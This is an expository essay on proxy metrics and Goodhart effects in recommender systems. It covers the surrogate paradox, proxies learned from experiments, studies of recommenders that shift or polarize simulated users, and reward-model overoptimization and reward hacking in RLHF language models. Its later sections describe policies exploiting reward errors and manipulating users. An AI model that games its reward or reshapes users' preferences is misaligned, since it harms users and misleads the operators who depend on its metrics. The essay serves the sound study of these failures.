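A policy can increase a behaviour that improves retention on average and still fail to improve retention. In *Criteria for surrogate end points*, Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) called this problem the *surrogate paradox* and showed that it can occur even with surrogates that meet several of the standard definitions. It had already occurred in medicine, where drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats turned out to increase deaths.

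Suppose the behaviour is watching a long series. Of the streaming service's members, 40% tend to accept recommendations. For them, a series crowds out the variety they came for and lowers their retention by 10 points. The other 60% choose for themselves. A series would raise their retention by 30 points, but they ignore the recommender. If the service could make every member watch a series, the average effect would be

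$$0.4 \times (-10) + 0.6 \times 30 = +14 \text{ points.}$$

A new policy recommends series to everyone. The 40% accept, and nothing changes for the 60%, so retention changes by $0.4 \times (-10) = -4$ points. Retention falls even though the policy increases a behaviour that helps on average.

The old log would be even more misleading. Suppose nobody in the 40% group used to watch series, and a third of the 60% group, or 20% of all members, found one without help. If retention is 60% for members who do not watch a series, then 90% of those who found one stayed, and the log shows a 30-point difference.

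| Basis for the forecast | Effect of watching a series (points) | Forecast change in retention (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of members in the old log | +30 | +12 |
| Randomized trial of the behaviour on all members | +14 | +5.6 |
| Members whose behaviour the policy changes | −10 | −4 |

The randomized trial in the second row removes the bias from hidden causes, but its forecast still has the wrong sign because it correctly estimates the average over all members, while the policy reaches only some of them. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) emphasizes that the surrogate paradox remains possible even when both average effects are positive and causal.

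*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions, from earlier work by Parast and colleagues, that together rule out the paradox. First, members with more of the behaviour must be more likely to stay under each policy. Second, the new policy must shift the behaviour upwards. Third, among members with the same amount of the behaviour, those on the new policy must be at least as likely to stay as those on the old one.

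The series example satisfies the first two conditions. Under the new policy, about 63% of series watchers stay, compared with 60% of other members, so watching a series still predicts staying. The third condition fails because the rate for series watchers was 90% under the old policy and is now about 63%. The service has to wait 90 days to see this drop, which is the delay the proxy was supposed to avoid.

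Paradoxes of this kind seem to be uncommon on real platforms. Most participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe did not consider reversals between short-term and long-term effects a prevalent concern. They thought the literature overstates them because they make interesting stories. The exceptions they named were changes to signals of content quality or relevance, aggressive monetization in games, and some pricing experiments. A recommender trained on engagement may well change the quality of what people see, so it is closer to the first exception than a typical product change is. The participants also agreed that systematic public evidence is scarce, since companies run few long experiments.

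### Learning the proxy from experiments instead of logs

Large companies can address the problem of hidden causes with experiments. Sigerson and colleagues estimate that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year. Each one that lasts long enough lets the company measure a change's effect on both the proxy and retention. The company can then check whether changes that raised likes also raised retention, rather than whether members who like more songs stay longer. Random assignment balances free time between the treatment and control groups, so free time should no longer produce a link between likes and staying.

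Free time still produces a correlation between likes and retention across experiments if the experiments are small. Suppose a change has no effect on anything, but by chance 50.1% of the treatment group have free time and only 49.9% of the control group do. The treatment group then likes 0.016 more songs per member, and its retention rate is 0.08 percentage points higher, which is 5 points per like. If the company plotted a thousand such experiments, the results would scatter around a line with the same slope as in the original log.

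Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments*, show that collecting more experiments does not remove this bias. Let $\Lambda$ stand for variances and covariances of the true effects across experiments, and $\Omega$ for the same quantities across individual members. If each experiment divides $n$ members equally between two groups, the fitted slope approaches

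$$\frac{\Lambda_{SY} + \tfrac{4}{n}\,\Omega_{SY}}{\Lambda_{SS} + \tfrac{4}{n}\,\Omega_{SS}}$$

as the number of experiments grows. The terms in $\Omega$ shrink only when the individual experiments get larger. Suppose that changes at the music service typically move likes by 0.01 per member and never affect retention, so the true slope is zero. With a million members in each experiment, the fitted slope would be about 2 points per like. With 15 million, it would be about 0.2.

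A company can measure $\Omega$ accurately from its whole membership and subtract it. Bibaut and colleagues tried this at Netflix on 96 comparisons between a treatment and a control group, using one short-term and one long-term metric. When they cut each experiment to a million members, the uncorrected slope was about 50% steeper than with 15 million. Their correction reduced the median bias in the covariance by about 63%. Teams at Netflix use the method to develop proxies.

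The corrected slope can be read as causal only under the further assumption that the changes' direct effects on retention, which bypass the proxy, are unrelated across experiments to their effects on the proxy. For example, if the changes that raised likes most also tended to clutter people's libraries, the slope would mix the effect of likes with the effect of clutter. Even when the assumption holds, the slope gives only the part of a new policy's effect on retention that passes through the proxy.

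### How well these proxies have done

Researchers at Google used a related method on 307 A/B tests of a recommender. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combined three metrics that experts had picked, choosing weights to maximize what they call *proxy quality*. This is the correlation between the effect an experiment measures on the proxy and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

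$$\frac{\text{correlation of the true effects}}{\sqrt{1 + \text{noise variance} / \text{variance of true proxy effects}}}.$$

A noisy metric can therefore be a poor proxy even if its true effects closely match the long-term effects. The larger the experiment, the more weight should go to metrics that are noisier but better aligned. The researchers chose the weights on three quarters of the tests and evaluated them on the rest, in rotation. Their table also includes a *proxy score*, which rises when the proxy and the long-term metric show significant effects in the same direction and falls when they show significant effects in opposite directions.

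| Metric | Share of tests with a significant effect | Proxy score | Proxy quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Combination from an earlier method | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| First metric alone | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Second metric alone | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |
| Third metric alone | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.030 |

The combination beats each of its parts on both measures of agreement, but its correlation of 0.302 is still modest. If the true effects are normally distributed around zero, as Tripuraneni and colleagues assume for this purpose, the measured proxy effect and the true long-term effect have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(0.302)/\pi$, or about 60%. Companies can do better by acting only on statistically significant results. Still, the experts had chosen all three metrics as relevant to long-term satisfaction, and one of them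 was nearly useless.

In *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments*, Chou, Gray and colleagues (2025) estimated how Netflix's main long-term metric would have changed if the company had used a different proxy to decide past tests. To avoid the winner's curse, they picked each test's winner using data from some of its members and measured the long-term effect on the rest. Across 123 tests, a launch rule based on a new proxy whose weights were learned from experiments would have increased the total gain in that metric by an estimated 33%. The p-values were between 0.07 and 0.09, so the evidence for an improvement is only suggestive. Netflix adopted the rule.

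The most reassuring numbers come from *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). The paper used tests of personalization algorithms at Netflix, with 1,098 treatment groups in all. It predicted each 63-day result from the first 14 days and compared the conclusions with those from the actual 63-day results.

- The two agreed in about 95% of cases on whether an effect was significantly positive, significantly negative or neither.
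- Of the versions that the 14-day forecast would have launched, 79% were also significantly positive at 63 days.
- The forecast found 65% of the versions that the 63-day results would have launched.
- It would never have launched a version that was significantly harmful at 63 days.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the missed winners matter less than they seem to. A company would need to run about 53% more tests to find the same number of winners, but with two-week tests it could run up to four times as many tests.

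Much of the 95% agreement comes from results that were not significant at either point, since about 79% of the 63-day results were not significant. Prediction was also easier because the proxy used early values of the same metric it was predicting, and the 63-day average includes the first 14 days. The results show that early effects on a metric are a good guide to later effects on it, but they are not evidence that likes or topic diversity would work equally well as proxies.

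### Past experiments did not maximize the proxy

Learning the proxy from experiments removes the bias caused by free time, but it relies on the next change resembling the earlier ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the true effects of every experiment, including the new one, come from the same distribution. They call this a strong assumption that does not suit every application, although they found no significant evidence against it in their tests. A policy trained to maximize the proxy differs from those experiments because training selects it for its effect on the proxy.

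Suppose the music service has run 100 randomized experiments, each of which raised likes by one song per member. In 90 of them, engineers improved the recommendations, and retention rose by 2 points. In the other 10, designers made the button more prominent, and retention did not change. The average gain is 1.8 points per like. Because the experiments were randomized, free time does not bias this average, and it is a good forecast for the next experiment drawn from the same mixture. The service then looks for the change that raises likes most. Enlarging the button is easier than improving recommendations, so it settles on a button that adds 4 likes. The average predicts that retention will rise by 7.2 points, but retention does not change. As with the two ways of reaching six topics, the average was right for the old mixture, but optimization changed the mixture.

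A workshop participant gave Sigerson and colleagues an example of this. A company finds that engagement on day 7 was correlated with engagement on day 60 in its past experiments. It then sends everyone a notification every seven days, which raises day-7 engagement for a reason absent from all the earlier experiments. Most participants thought a surrogate works only for experiments of the same class as those it was learned from, so one learned from notification experiments could badly mislead a team working on ranking. But at least one thought a broadly defined surrogate could apply across classes.

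The experiments that run long enough to measure long-term effects are also unrepresentative. Teams tend to end ordinary tests early when the effects are very large in either direction, so long-running tests rarely include changes with such large effects. A policy trained hard on a proxy should produce a larger proxy effect than these tests cover. Teams are especially quick to end tests that look bad, so there is also less evidence on how well a surrogate works when a change does harm.

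A successful proxy can also become less reliable as teams use it. Chou and colleagues assume that launch decisions in some tests do not alter the effects in others, which they say could fail if past launches radically changed the design of later tests. By the time they wrote, Netflix had computed the new proxy for 257 tests. Once teams know which metric decides a launch, they have a reason to propose changes that move it, and later experiments may differ from the 123 that supported its adoption.

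The objection is weaker where optimization is mild. Netflix's 200 tests had between five and six treatment groups each, and picking the best of six versions that engineers designed for other reasons puts little optimization pressure on the proxy. Training a recommender on the same proxy, by contrast, searches an enormous number of policies. The personalization algorithms in those tests had also been trained on some reward, so past experiments do involve some optimization. For a retention proxy, the question is whether any of them tested a policy trained on that proxy, or one much like it, as hard as the company now intends to train.

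Adding more behaviours to the proxy would make it harder to raise the score without improving retention, and Athey and colleagues recommend multiple surrogates for a similar reason. But to learn the weights from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long-term experiments as the proxy has components, and few companies have many. A proxy with three components leaves out many of the paths to retention, while one with hundreds has to get most of its weights from logs, which are confounded by hidden causes. A company could add policies trained on the proxy to its collection of experiments, as a few published trials of optimized proxies have in effect done. But each policy adds only one data point after months, and the next round of training may raise the score in a different way.

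## Adversarial Goodhart, when someone or something searches for the proxy's errors

In the watch-hours example, the score was wrong for anyone who watched 4 hours a day, even if nobody was looking for its errors. In adversarial Goodhart, someone or something searches for them. For Manheim and Garrabrant, the searcher is another agent with its own goal, such as a creator who wants a larger audience and learns what the ranking rewards. A training algorithm has no such goal, but it can find the errors an attacker would look for by trying enough ways to raise the score. It can also raise the score by changing users so that they are easier to predict.

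### Creators who learn what the ranking rewards

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases by where the agent's incentive comes from. In *adversarial misalignment*, the agent already wants something and uses the company's selection to get it. Their simple model is

$$M_R = G_R + X, \qquad M_A = G_A \cdot X.$$

The company selects items by the metric $M_R$, which is its goal $G_R$ plus an error $X$. The agent puts forward items with a high product $G_A X$, where $G_A$ is the agent's own goal. Items with a high $M_R$ tend to have a large positive $X$, so the company ends up selecting items that serve the agent.

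In a *cobra effect*, the company itself creates the incentive by rewarding whatever scores well. The name comes from a story, possibly a legend, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people began to breed them.

Suppose the streaming service lets studios assign topic labels to their own episodes, and its score adds 2 points for each distinct topic a member watches. In the log, a ten-part cooking series had one label and added 2 points. If the studio gives every episode a different label, the same series adds 20 points and the recommender promotes it, although members are no more likely to stay. The score predicted retention in the log because studios labelled their episodes consistently, and the reward for topics gave them a reason to stop doing so. Google's diversity measure would be harder to manipulate this way, because Wang and colleagues grouped items by what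 the same people consumed in succession.

An A/B test would miss most of this effect. If 5% of members are on the new policy, relabelling can win the studio extra viewers only among that 5%, so the studio has little reason to relabel until the company launches the policy for everyone. Creators also see their audience figures but not the company's score, so they would have to learn by trial and error what raises the score.

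The evidence on adversarial Goodhart is mostly conceptual or anecdotal. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) discusses real-world cases of Goodhart's law and argues that the online environment and current business practices make such failures worse. Neither that paper nor Manheim and Garrabrant's measures how creators respond to a learned retention score.

### Policies that change their users

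A recommendation can change what a user wants next, which affects later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call it *user tampering* when a policy takes advantage of this. Their test compares the learned policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' interests. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same situation, the learned policy exploits user tampering.

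Kasirzadeh and Evans demonstrated it in a simulation where a recommender shows each user 30 political articles, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking any other. Seeing right-wing articles raises this user's chance of clicking left-wing ones afterwards, up to a maximum of 75%. They based this rule loosely on studies of polarization on social media.

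The learned policy inferred a user's leaning in roughly the first quarter of the session, showed mostly opposing articles in the second quarter, and then showed mostly articles from the user's own side. It did the same with users who were not part of its training. For the left-wing user, 30 left-wing articles at the initial click rate would bring 12 clicks on average. If showing ten right-wing articles first were enough to raise that rate to its 75% maximum, those ten would bring one click and the 20 left-wing articles that followed would bring 15, for a total of 16.

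The researchers programmed the simulated users to become polarized, so the result shows that a standard algorithm will use such an effect if it exists, but not how strong the effect is in real people. The benefit was also small, since a simple rule that recommended the first ten articles at random and then kept to the source with the best click rate earned similar rewards. Repeated training runs still arrived at the polarizing policy, so such a policy can emerge even when there is little to gain from it.

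In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who chose less randomly when they had certain preferences. These preferences made users easier to satisfy, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users toward them. The researchers valued the items each user chose in three ways: by the user's preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

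| Policy | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained on long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained on all three measures over the long term | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The policy trained on long-term engagement achieved the most engagement, but users' choices had negative value when judged by their initial preferences. Carroll and colleagues designed the environment so that influencing users would increase engagement. They note that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind real recommenders have.

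In the same simulation, a model of users fitted to logs from earlier policies greatly underestimated the harm from a policy trained inside it to maximize long-term engagement. The model predicted engagement accurately (6.49, compared with an actual 6.40), but it predicted a total of 7.17 over all three measures when the actual total was 3.36.

Engagement actually rose in both simulations, so whether a retention proxy would fail in this way depends on what users do later. If a policy narrowed members' tastes to one genre, and they tired of it and cancelled before day 90, the score would be wrong in the same way as for the very long series described earlier.

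### How training finds errors without looking for them

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a paper on language models, Gao and colleagues use "adversarial Goodhart" only for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. They did not expect this from the models they studied, which were not capable enough. A much simpler process can also find a network's errors.

Training adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises the score fastest. Because the score is the true effect plus an error, training moves the parameters partly in the direction that raises the error fastest. Suppose the policy has 10,000 parameters, and a small step in the direction of fastest error growth would raise the error by 5 points. A step of the same length in a random direction would typically change the error by only $5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$ points, and be as likely to lower it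 as raise it.

This suggests that we can separate adversarial from extremal Goodhart by imagining an equally large but undirected change of policy and asking whether it would have produced errors as bad. In the watch-hours example it would. The line overrates retention by almost 18 points for anyone who watches 4 hours a day, so a software fault that changed viewing at random would produce the same error for every member it pushed to 4 hours. But a random reshuffle of a catalogue of 10,000 titles would rarely recommend the relabelled cooking series, whereas a policy trained on the score would recommend it constantly.

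Picking the highest of 10,000 noisy scores is also a search, so the thought experiment does not separate adversarial from regressional Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart requires another agent, which excludes errors found by the company's own training algorithm. A directed search makes rare errors matter much more, whichever type of Goodhart it is called.

### Recommenders trained on another recommender's scores

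Several experiments have used one recommender's scores as the reward for another. Researchers first train a language model on purchase histories to predict the product a customer will choose next. They then train it further on scores from SASRec, a conventional recommender trained on similar histories and then frozen. These scores are called *collaborative rewards* because they reflect patterns across many customers. The true goal is to predict the customer's actual next choice, which the researchers hold back.

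*Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) reports that the collaborative reward kept rising even as accuracy fell, and that a reward based on similarity in meaning between products did the same. The best of the four rewards tested gave credit only for the correct product and penalized wrong answers more heavily when they were harder to rule out. *MiniOneRec* (2025) also found that a collaborative reward made recommendations significantly worse, and suggested reward hacking as the cause. The two papers share several authors, so their evidence is not fully independent.

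As described earlier, Li and colleagues' collaborative reward reduced the variety of products that the language model ranked first, and subtracting each product's average score reversed this. To find which part of the score was responsible, they estimated that average from 4,000 purchase histories and split every score into the average, which was the same for all customers, and a remainder specific to the customer. They then trained the same starting model for 400 steps on the whole score, on each part, and on control rewards. The table shows the results when the model named products by a sequence of content-based codes.

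| Reward | Beauty: next product in top ten | Beauty: different products ranked first | Sports: next product in top ten | Sports: different products ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 8.51% | 1,317 | 4.73% | 840 |
| Random numbers | 8.49% | 1,313 | 4.76% | 840 |
| Whole SASRec score | 8.43% | 837 | 4.18% | 169 |
| Product's average score only | 3.18% | 32 | 3.06% | 15 |
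| Customer-specific remainder only | 8.13% | 1,830 | 4.33% | 699 |
| *SASRec ranking the catalogue itself* | 6.95% | 3,407 | 3.81% | 1,356 |

The model trained on the averages alone ranked only 32 different beauty products first across all customers. Doubling the weight of the average in the full score cut the number of beauty products from 837 to 358. Li and colleagues thus show that the customer-independent part contributes to the narrowing, but not why training exploits it.

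One plausible reason is that this part is easier to learn. Suppose product A scores 5 for everyone, while product B scores 8 for a quarter of customers and 2 for the rest. A policy that shows the two equally often averages 4.25. Showing everyone A raises the average to 5, and showing B to the customers it suits and A to the rest raises it to 5.75. Half of the possible gain requires no knowledge of the customer, and three in four training examples favour A. A policy that has learned only to show everyone A will have a higher score and less variety.

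Recommendations can lose variety without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues tested two datasets with two ways of naming products, and the share of customers whose next product was in the top ten fell significantly in only one of the four combinations. But accuracy did fall for customers whose next product was of middling popularity. In the sports data above, the model's success rate for them fell from 1.23% to 0.54%. Making the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times stronger had almost no effect on variety. It changed the number of different products ranked first by at most about 23.

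The last row of the table suggests another explanation for falling accuracy. SASRec was less accurate than the language model it was helping to train, so the language model would have become less accurate even if it had copied SASRec's rankings perfectly. If the same was true in the two 2025 papers, a rising reward with falling accuracy would not by itself show that training had found unusual errors in the score.

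The random reward comes closest to the undirected change in the thought experiment. It left the number of products ranked first within 21 of the starting value in all four combinations. But this may be because random rewards tend to cancel out and so move the model less, and Li and colleagues did not match how far the model moved under each reward. With single-code product names and a learning rate about three times higher, random rewards did reduce the number of sports products ranked first, from 463 to 356, while the collaborative reward reduced it to 133.

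### Predicted rewards and real feedback at Kuaishou

Li and colleagues worked with historical data, so no customer responded to the new recommendations. Kuaishou compared two kinds of reward on live users, as described in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025). Its original OneRec system learned from a reward model, which combined predictions of several kinds of behaviour into one score. The alternative based rewards on what users actually did. A video earned a reward of 1 if the user's watching time ranked in the top quarter, after adjusting for the video's length and the user's habits, −1 if the user marked it as disliked, and 0 otherwise.

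| Change relative to the original OneRec | Reward model | Real feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the main app | +0.269% | +0.299% |
| Time in the Lite app | +0.163% | +0.213% |
| Likes in the main app | +6.552% | +2.435% |
| Comments in the main app | +15.472% | +0.944% |

Users spent more time in the app with real feedback, but the differences of 0.03 and 0.05 percentage points are below the 0.1% that Kuaishou treats as significant. They are also smaller than the variation between experiments. In another test of the same feedback method against the same baseline, time rose by 0.227% in the main app and 0.353% in the Lite app.

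The two methods also differed in that the reward model gave credit for interactions such as comments, while the feedback method mainly rewarded watching. Interactions rose more under the reward model. The Kuaishou team names reward hacking as a risk of reward models, but this comparison does not measure it. If the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model, any resulting loss in time spent was too small to detect here.

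Real feedback removes the prediction errors, but watch time is still a proxy for retention. In a later one-week test of a larger model trained only on feedback, time in the main app rose by 0.467% and a seven-day retention measure rose by 0.069%. When this model handled every request in a separate group of users, views of new videos fell by 44.7% in the main app. A drop that large could affect what creators post, which a short test on a small group of users would not reveal.

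### A ranking model as the reward at JD.com

*OxygenREC-v2* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese retailer JD.com, similarly argues that a separately trained ranking model is unreliable on recommendations unlike those it learned from, so a policy trained on that model can raise its reward without recommending better products. The paper compares such a policy with one trained on customers' logged clicks, cart additions and orders.

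Using the ranking model as the reward raised the share of cases in which the customer engaged with the first recommended product from 4.62% to 5.54%. But the share with at least one such product in a list of 512 recommendations fell from 43.24% to 43.09%. The system trained on logged behaviour reached 5.64% and 44.14% on the same two measures.

However, that system also differed in its earlier training, which specified the kind of behaviour the model should aim for. With supervised training alone, it reached 5.52% and 43.65%, so more than half of its advantage on the longer list did not depend on the new rewards. JD.com's live tests do not show how much reward hacking the change avoided, because they compared the new system with the models then in production, not with the version trained on the ranking model.

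### From clicks and purchases to retention

SASRec's scores predicted the next purchase, Kuaishou's reward model predicted watching and interactions, and JD.com's ranking model scored products by how customers would respond to them within a shopping session. None of these learned rewards predicted retention, so the sizes of the effects can't be carried over to a retention proxy.

Training can probably find the shortcut through customer-independent scores. Some titles will have a high average credit in the streaming service's score, and training may learn to recommend them to everyone before it learns which members they suit. The score would rise, and the service might see little change in average accuracy while members with less common tastes got worse recommendations.

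Kuaishou's alternative would work less well for the streaming service. Kuaishou could replace predicted watching with actual watching because users' watching is visible almost immediately. The streaming service has to wait 90 days for the real outcome, and exploitation of its score could go unnoticed for that long.

How easily training can exploit a retention score also depends on how the service calculates the credit for a recommendation. If the service waits to see what members watch and like, the policy can exploit the score's errors only through members' real behavior, and every attempt uses up a recommendation to a real member. If it instead trains a network to predict the credit for any title in advance, training can search that network directly for errors. In each of Li and colleagues' 400-step training runs on SASRec's scores, the algorithm tried more than 300,000 candidate recommendations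 without showing one to a customer.

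## The parallel with reward-model overoptimization in language models

Chatbot developers also train on a learned proxy. They want answers that people prefer, but people can't rate the millions of answers a model produces during training, so a network predicts their ratings instead. Researchers can reproduce this setup cheaply in a laboratory, so they have measured the effects of heavy optimization far more precisely than anyone has for retention.

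### How the parts correspond

The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers fine-tune a language model on good answers. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$, and the developers fit a reward model $r$ so that the probability of an annotator preferring answer $y$ to answer $y'$ is

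$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}.$$

Finally, the developers train the language model to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned model they started from and $\tau$ sets the penalty for moving away from it.

| Language model | Recommender |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The member's situation |
| Answer | The recommended title |
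| Starting model | Old policy |
| Human preference | Retention |
| Annotators' comparisons | Logged outcomes of past members |
| Reward model | Learned retention proxy |

A reward model's labels come from annotators who compare two answers side by side, whereas a retention label is a single yes or no on whether a member stayed after receiving hundreds of recommendations.

Some recommenders already use this method almost unchanged. One is Kuaishou's OneRec, although its team removed the KL penalty because supervised training continued at the same time and kept the model stable, according to *OneRec Technical Report*.

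### An experiment with an artificial judge

Measuring how far a trained model drifts from human preference would take an enormous number of human ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used its score, which they called the *gold reward*, as a stand-in for the true goal. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of them. Then they optimized against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

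The researchers optimized against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, while the model's parameters stay the same. In reinforcement learning, training changes the parameters. For both methods, the researchers measured the distance between the optimized policy $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ as $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

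The gold reward first rose and then fell as the optimization continued. Two curves fitted the results well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values. For example, if best-of-n had $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the slope of its curve would be $1 - 0.4d$, so the peak would be at $d = 2.5$.

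| Distance $d$ | Answers to choose from | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2.5 | 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 200 billion | 0 |

In this example, best-of-n would lose the whole gain only at 200 billion answers to one prompt, which nobody will generate. Reinforcement learning can go much further, because each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. On the reinforcement-learning curve, the gain peaks at about 37% of the distance at which it disappears, whatever the coefficients.

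The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then successfully predicted results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement-learning curve is less reliable near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gold reward took longer to fall. More data helped too, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference, while using four times as many comparisons did.

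A larger policy did not make overoptimization worse. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the simulations by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt described earlier, more capable policies often did more harm. Pan and colleagues chose proxies with known flaws that only a capable policy could fully exploit, which may explain the difference. Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, so their result is weak evidence that a stronger recommender would be safe.

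### Reading the curves by the four kinds of Goodhart effect

Gao and colleagues link each coefficient to a kind of Goodhart effect. The proxy score rises roughly linearly with $d$, while the gold reward starts with a shallower slope, $\alpha$, and they interpret the difference between the slopes as regressional Goodhart. By the noise formula given earlier, regressional Goodhart with normal errors can't make the gold reward fall, so they attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to extremal Goodhart. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data but stop being better at lengths the data don't include.

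"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" predicts that causal Goodhart will look like regressional Goodhart in its reward curves. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a proxy may learn to reward length, and training will then produce longer answers that contain no more information. The paper predicts no adversarial Goodhart.

This reading is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The true reward can also rise and then fall because of heavy-tailed errors, or because of the geometry Karwowski and colleagues described, in which training runs out of harmless ways to raise the proxy. A fitted $\beta$ does not show which of these causes is responsible.

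The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of the retention problem, which is that the proxy's inputs omit some causes of retention, such as free time. In the experiment, the gold model and the proxy receive the same text, so the proxy's input contains everything that determines the gold reward. A larger proxy reduced $\beta$ in that setting, but a larger retention model would still overestimate the effect of likes.

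### What the KL penalty did

Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given distance but didn't change the gold reward there. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would have. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

If the language-model result carries over, a penalty can keep the streaming service's policy from going past the peak, but it won't raise the peak. The service would also have to choose the strength of the penalty without seeing the gold curve. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain, so a distance that is safe for one training method may not be safe for another.

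Some teams have removed the separate reward model instead. *OneSearch-V2* (2026), a search-system paper, argues that such models overfit a narrow part of the historical logs, and replaces them with direct feedback from behaviour. In language models, however, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimization, which trains on preference data without a separate reward model, degrades in a similar way at high KL divergence. Fresh feedback on the new policy's output should help more than changing the algorithm but keeping the same data.

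### How much optimization the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence the policy may use, $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the gold reward across answers, and $p$ the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The average gain over the starting policy is then at most

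$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Both limits come from picking the largest of several random draws. The largest of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the mean. If the starting policy chooses evenly among $N$ answers, always picking the best one uses a KL divergence of $\log N$, so a budget of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The other limit comes from the data. A set of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit any one prompt. In the model, the comparisons carry no information about the remaining answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those $2pM$.

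Aouad and colleagues prove that a suitable proxy can reach this bound up to a constant factor. They recommend letting $K$ grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

In the formula, the gain levels off once $K$ exceeds the limit set by the data, and never falls. The proof uses the expected gold reward given all the comparisons as its proxy. This proxy is calibrated, so optimizing it harder doesn't lower the expected gold reward. A trained network only approximates that proxy, so optimizing it harder can lower the gold reward, as Gao and colleagues saw.

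To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on $M$ comparisons, with $M$ between 600 and 300,000. For each of 128 new prompts, they had the proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers. They varied the number of answers and recorded the peak average gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. A linear fit in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and did slightly better when the labels were noisy. The two are hard to distinguish because $\log M$ only doubles over the whole range, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. Both fits imply that the returns to more data diminish quickly.

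### What this suggests when retention labels are few

Suppose the streaming service has a million retention labels and 1% of them are relevant to a given member's situation. If each label counted as one comparison, $pM$ would be 10,000 and the suggested budget would be $\log 10{,}000 = 9.2$. With only 10,000 labels, $pM$ would be 100 and the budget would be 4.6. Losing 99% of the labels would halve the budget and reduce the attainable gain by about 29%. A service with few labels should therefore keep its new policy closer to the old one, but it could still get much of the gain.

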